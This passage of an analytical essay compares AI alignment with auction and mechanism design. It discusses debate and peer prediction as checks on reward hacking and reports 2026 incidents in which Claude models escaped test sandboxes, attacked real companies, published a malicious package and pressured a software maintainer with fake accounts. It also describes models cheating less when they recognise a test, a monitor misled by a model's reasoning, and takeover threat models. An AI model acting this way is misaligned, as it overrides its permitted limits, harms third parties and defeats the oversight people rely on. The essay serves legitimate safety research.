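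In the earlier example, a worker who received 30% of output gained 21 from careful work. Suppose the worker also knows of a gamble that takes no effort, with an 80% chance of producing 100 and a 20% chance of causing damage of 1,000. The employer can't fine the worker, so the worker expects to gain 0.8 × 30 = 24 from the gamble and takes it. The employer loses 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 70 = 144 on average. The same contract guaranteed the employer a profit of at least 49 when nothing the worker did could cause a loss. The Institute wants economists to find the best rules for agents that might have such options, even if those rules make the agents less useful.

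The agenda also covers what AI models will choose to reveal, how their limited reasoning will affect their choices, and how to stop them colluding. The UK AI Security Institute has begun to fund this research. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists a grant to Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues among the first from a £27 million programme. Besides incentives, they will study what an AI system should remember or forget, a choice that designers of human institutions don't have.

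### Debate

If a developer can't tell whether an answer is good, another AI model may help. In debate, one model gives an answer, a critic argues against it and a judge decides. Each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge can be less capable than either.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. The researchers trained a Gemini model to play both solver and critic, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

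Without a critic, the solver learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This is valuable because developers who don't know the right answers can't see when accuracy has started to fall.

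The experiment also suggests that rewards can matter more than instructions. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws, but they learned to attack almost everything because they earned more by winning. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned during training to ignore this instruction because correct answers won more debates. These results support Bergemann and colleagues' decision to analyse AI systems through their incentives. However, an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than an inclination the model has learned, and Kenton and colleagues did not test whether rewards can override a learned inclination.

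The details of the rules mattered as much as they did in Plott's test beds. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. When the researchers allowed draws, or used a critic that did not learn alongside the solver, debate worked no better than using no critic. The researchers cannot fully explain why the successful version kept the judge reliable. It is also unclear whether debate would work as well on questions of judgement, where a persuasive argument is harder to check than a calculation.

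In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge, without training either of them. In three of five combinations of models and tasks, a critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points, and in the other two it made no difference. Two conditions explained the pattern: the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A developer needs to know whether both conditions hold, but doesn't have to predict what the critic will say.

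### Scoring answers against one another

Peer prediction dispenses with the judge's verdict altogether. It rewards a model if its answer helps to predict what other models will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a third model, which they call the expert, to make the predictions. Model A's score for its effect on the prediction of model B's answer is

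log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

Suppose the expert initially thinks there is a 50% chance that B will give a certain answer, and B does give it. If seeing A's answer raised the expert's estimate to 80%, A scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If it lowered the estimate to 25%, A scores log(0.25/0.5) = −0.69. An honest, informative answer usually helps the expert predict B's answer, because it reveals something about the question B is also answering.

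Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. Real models do not share all their beliefs, so the researchers also prove an approximate version for large and varied groups. Both results are weaker than strategy-proofness, because honesty is best only if the others are honest too.

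Qiu and colleagues tested the method by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, which made its answers less accurate. Retraining it with peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. They also tested whether scores could tell honest models from deceptive ones. An ordinary AI judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it became more reliable as the gap grew.

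Honesty here means that a model reports what it believes. If several models have learned the same mistake, each one's wrong answer helps predict the others', so the method may reward the shared error.

Bergemann and colleagues use a similar method to control actions as well as answers. They prove that if different types of agent hold different beliefs about one another, the designer can achieve any outcome the agents can carry out. The designer scores each agent's report against the others' reports and makes the stakes large enough to outweigh any gain from lying. Such large rewards would bankrupt an auctioneer, but a developer can increase a training reward without spending money. However, the designer must know exactly what each type believes about the others, and Robert Wilson advised economists not to rely on that kind of detail. Bergemann and colleagues therefore present the result as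 a benchmark and say that designers may want more robust rules.

Both proofs show that one model can't gain by lying alone, but neither rules out several models colluding, as bidders sometimes do, by agreeing on answers unrelated to the question. The UK AI Security Institute warns that AI models may coordinate in ways people would not expect, which would make collusion harder to detect. It also asks what it would mean for two models to be independent enough for one to check the other.

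## How AI systems differ from bidders and job applicants

Phone companies competing for a licence have separate owners and bank accounts, whereas two AI models may be copies of each other or have learned from much the same data, which makes it harder to be sure that one will check the other. Premise 4, that alignment resembles institutional design in the ways that matter, can hold despite many such differences. A difference weakens the premise if it forces developers to predict something that market designers could ignore or take for granted. Other differences help developers, who can do things to a model that nobody can do to a bidder.

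### Where a participant's aims come from

Phone companies already wanted profit, so the FCC's auction rules only had to direct that desire. AI developers, however, use rewards to create a model's aims, and they may not create the ones they intended.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, made an influential version of this argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens the processes in the model that led to it. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of spotting rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in, but they don't automatically make the robot want the button pressed. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because its training never reinforced thoughts about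 buttons.

Turner argues that selecting models for earning reward need not produce models that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room. Training then favours a robot that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks the goal or the reward. Evolution likewise selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it did not make people care about that above all else.

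If Turner is right, a training reward works differently from a price in an auction. Bidders think about the price beforehand and choose the bid they expect to profit from most, whereas a training reward comes after the action and changes the model. A proof that honesty earns the most reward therefore shows which behaviour training should favour, but not that the finished model will care about reward, or that it will stay honest when nobody is rewarding it.

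In a later essay, Turner separates two behaviours that people often call reward hacking. Models frequently find unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program. Seeking reward for its own sake, for example by tampering with the code that calculates it, seems much rarer. When Anthropic researchers tried to nudge a Claude model towards such tampering step by step, it changed its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is limited evidence, because a model could care about reward without tampering, and Turner acknowledges that different motives can produce identical behaviour.

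Turner also thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a model would start reinforcement learning with no concept of reward, but language models have already been trained on text about rewards and about AI systems that seek them. Reinforcement learning could strengthen those ideas. Others had doubted his argument from the start. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, recounts a dispute in which the writer known as gwern argued that a broad range of learning algorithms do produce reward-seekers. If gwern is right, models are more like bidders in one respect, since a model that seeks reward resembles a company that seeks profit. But such a model would also have a reason to interfere with the scoring.

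Bergemann and colleagues have a reply that avoids this dispute. On one interpretation they offer, an AI system's "preferences" are only shorthand for coherent behaviour. If its choices are stable and consistent, economists can describe the system as if it were maximising something, whatever is happening inside it, much as they do with companies. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent.

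The mathematics still works under this reply, but a description of past choices also has to hold in new situations. Suppose all the rubbish in the robot's training was red. "It wants rubbish in the bin" and "it wants red things in the bin" would fit its record equally well, but only the second implies that it will bin a child's red toy. Bergemann and colleagues add that an AI system's preferences usually depend on its instructions, so they may change from one task to the next. The FCC could assume that companies would want profit under any rules it chose, whereas AI developers need a conditional forecast of what a model will pursue in circumstances that its training did not cover.

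### Participants who can leave the auction

Companies found loopholes in the FCC's auction rules, but they couldn't rewrite the auction software or take a rival's licence. Designers usually assume they know roughly what participants can do. In the summer of 2026, AI companies discovered that they had misjudged what AI systems could do in their own tests.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown security flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a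 fourth in August and disclosed it in September.

All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. They said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
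|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software | Decided that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
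| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Hardly ever considered that they might have nothing to do with the exercise |

Mythos 5 went the furthest. It needed an email address to publish the package, and getting one required a phone number, so it tried to find money to pay for a number. When that failed, it found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026.

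In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It revised that view in September after a longer investigation. It found that the models had pursued their task recklessly and that their reasoning was biased, because they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from several points in its run and made that evidence clearer. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to conceal their actions, work with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

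A separate incident occurred in July, during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

A defender of the comparison with auctions could reply that the test environments were poorly isolated, and that isolating them better is an ordinary engineering task, like the testing Plott's team did when it paid students to attack the auction software. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and UK AISI argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Engineers can build that kind of isolation without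 forecasting a model's aims.

Developers do have to predict the most a model could do if it tried, including how it could influence another model's judgments. OpenAI's models got through a flaw nobody had known about. Checking a model's actions as it works offers some protection, but the checks can fail. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

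### Subjects who recognise the test bed

The students in Plott's test beds knew they were in a laboratory, but this did little harm because they earned money for the same kind of behaviour that would earn companies money in the real auction. AI developers should be able to do better than Plott, since they can test the model they plan to release instead of a stand-in. But the results carry over only if the model behaves the same way once people are using it. A model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently after release.

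UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure alone doesn't show that considering this changed the model's behavior.

Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested does affect behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to see whether this awareness had influenced a specific choice. It had in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the choices had changed, so readers cannot correct the test results for the effect.

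A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from one task and a few days' work, so the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

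Suppose, however, that a model cheats 34% of the time when it suspects nothing and 7% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of the developer's trials but only 10% of real tasks, the cheating rates will be

in trials: 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%

in real use: 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 34% = 31.3%.

Running more trials would give the developer a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

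Awareness can also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the capture-the-flag incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In every one of those runs, it reasoned as if the surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. Although this was correct, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against disregarding the result in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after running similar simulations of the British incident. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that people were simulated, and it frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In the actual incidents, it had used the same excuse for attacking real targets.

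Such tests are hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

Researchers can try to measure and reduce models' awareness that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, looked for sabotage of safety research, and examined whether the models could tell evaluation from deployment. If a model can't tell the difference, its behaviour in tests should be a better guide to its behaviour in use. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals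 so they can detect awareness that a model doesn't mention and alter the relevant internal activity during a test.

These methods might eventually make AI test beds as informative as Plott's. For now, Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its own risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Developers need a conditional forecast of what a model will do when it believes its actions have real consequences, and they cannot get one directly from a test that the model recognises as a test.

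### Mistakes that allow no second try

New Zealand lost money on its second-price auctions, but it could change the rules for the next one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some mistakes with advanced AI would leave no chance to try again. He calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes".

Suppose a model could, given the opportunity, take control of the computers it runs on and keep people from regaining control. If the developers rely on the model's motives to stop it, they can't test those motives by giving it a real opportunity, because a failure would be a disaster. They have to train and test it in safe situations and hope that it behaves equally well in dangerous ones. This becomes harder as models become more capable, because fewer situations are safe. A model that was extremely good at manipulating people, for instance, might be dangerous even to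 talk to.

Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers also got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. And a model only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will meet, not in every imaginable one.

Getting through the first dangerous situation safely would be evidence that the developers' methods work, but later models will bring new dangers, each with its own chance of failure. If 20 such dangers each carry an independent 2% chance of irreversible failure, the chance of getting through them all is 0.98^20, or about 67%. A government that held 20 auctions with the same failure rate would expect fewer than one to fail, and could rerun any that did.

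People who favour gradual deployment expect smaller failures to give warning of larger ones. Popper recommended reform in small steps for the same reason. The incidents of 2026, which Anthropic describes as "valuable warning shots", led to changes. Anthropic introduced monitors that stop a training or test run if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

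The incidents also show how easily people can miss a warning. Anthropic's first search missed the earliest incident, which happened in January, and the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. These models made no effort to hide what they were doing. A more capable model that wanted to avoid correction might give no such warning, and Carlsmith lists models that actively undermine safety efforts among the things that make his central problem worse.

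Gradual deployment therefore depends on the prediction that visible, reversible failures will come before irreversible ones. The FCC did not need this prediction because almost nothing that could go wrong in one auction would have prevented it from holding another.

### New models every few months

Roth and Peranson could test their algorithm on five years of old applications because each year's doctors were much like the previous year's. But AI developers regularly replace the participants in their mechanisms with more capable ones. Before the Fable 5.2 experiment, peralice had published a post about models that often kept cheating even when it was obvious they were being tested. According to peralice, the new model made this finding out of date within four days.

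Models don't change steadily in one direction either. In Anthropic's simulation of the capture-the-flag incidents, the share of runs with a severely harmful action was as follows:

| Models | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Four models from the Claude 4 series (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and Sonnet 4.6) | 21% to 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
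| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Mythos 5 is a clear outlier, although the exact rates of bad behaviour call for caution because an AI auditor was actively trying to provoke it. Extrapolating from the Claude 4 series would have led to badly wrong predictions about Mythos 5, and predictions about the next models would also have been wrong if extrapolated from Mythos 5.

A choice during training probably explains part of this. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on deliberately impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The other was trained without these tasks and was penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse in Anthropic's alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more useful, so Anthropic released it.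 Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake.

That decision rested on a conditional forecast that removing the exercises would do little harm. Developers have to make such forecasts whenever they change the training setup, and the tests available at the time did not show that this one was wrong.

Later models may also be harder to supervise. UK AISI finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how the auditing, monitoring and investigation of AI systems are likely to change.

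Developers have some control over how quickly new models replace old ones. The FCC couldn't stop phone companies from hiring better advisers, but an AI developer can keep using an old model until the new one has passed its tests. Developers can also prefer rules that depend little on who the participant is, as Robert Wilson advised auction designers to do. A rule that keeps a model away from customers' bank details needs less revision than a reward tuned to one model's habits. Even so, the range *T* for which the rules work has to include the next model. Developers can use capability trends to help estimate what that model will be able to do, but they have no comparable trend for what it will be inclined to do.

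### Rerunning, inspecting and retraining a participant

Roth and Peranson could rerun the Match with old lists, but they couldn't put the same doctors back in the same position to see whether they would write different ones. AI developers can do this with a model by restarting it from any point in a recorded run, changing one thing and comparing the results.

In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the fact that its internal research model, the most recent of the three, stopped when it realised that its target was real. In its investigation, the company later restarted that model many times from the point where it had stopped. The model backed off in only about 5.5% of the reruns, so the original result seems to have been largely luck. An economist who sees a bidder drop out once cannot rerun the decision to check whether it was luck.

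Reruns can also distinguish between possible causes. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Similar changes had little effect on Mythos 5. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident but probably not the Mythos 5 one. Starting a different model partway through another model's run is less reliable, because the new model continues from actions it might never have taken.

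Carlsmith thinks these advantages could support a rigorous behavioural science of AI. Controlled experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics and law restrict them. Researchers can quickly test a model on a vast range of safe prompts and repeat the tests after every change in training. Carlsmith adds that AI systems might deserve moral concern, which could limit these experiments too. He imagines a button that displays a summary of a model's behaviour in every situation that is safe to test. The button would help with most of the predictions AI developers need, but it would leave out the dangerous situations in which a mistake would matter most.

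Developers can also look for evidence inside the model. When Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during the Mythos 5 incident, they found weak signs that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed that its surroundings were simulated. No auctioneer can check a bidder's statements in this way. But weak signs cannot support a guarantee, so developers can use inspection to inform a forecast of the model's behaviour, but they still need the forecast.

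Retraining gives developers a still greater power because it changes the participant instead of the rules. The FCC could fine a company for signalling to its rivals, but it couldn't make the company less inclined to do so. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it further on a wider set of alignment exercises. Anthropic found that the copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released version averaged 4.1. Because the retrained copy and the released version came from the same starting point, this is fairly good evidence that the exercises helped, at least in simulated tests.

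Retraining reduces the need to get everything right in advance. But it also brings back the problem of unstable aims, because the retrained model is a slightly different participant and may have changed in ways nobody intended. Developers have to predict which earlier test results still apply, or run the tests again.

### Rewards that cost nothing to pay

The free rewards that Bergemann and colleagues use to overcome the temptation to lie also weaken a classic limit on what rules can achieve. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rules can ensure every worthwhile trade, but their proof assumes that no outsider contributes money. In the earlier example of a buyer and a seller, honest reporting required an outsider to supply 2. If the buyer and seller are AI agents trading for reward points, the developer can supply the 2 points without spending money.

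A developer's unlimited supply of reward points is an advantage while training continues and the points are shaping the agents' behaviour. After training, an agent that never came to care about points has no reason to honour a bargain that offers them. The developer must therefore still predict what aims the agents will learn from those rewards.
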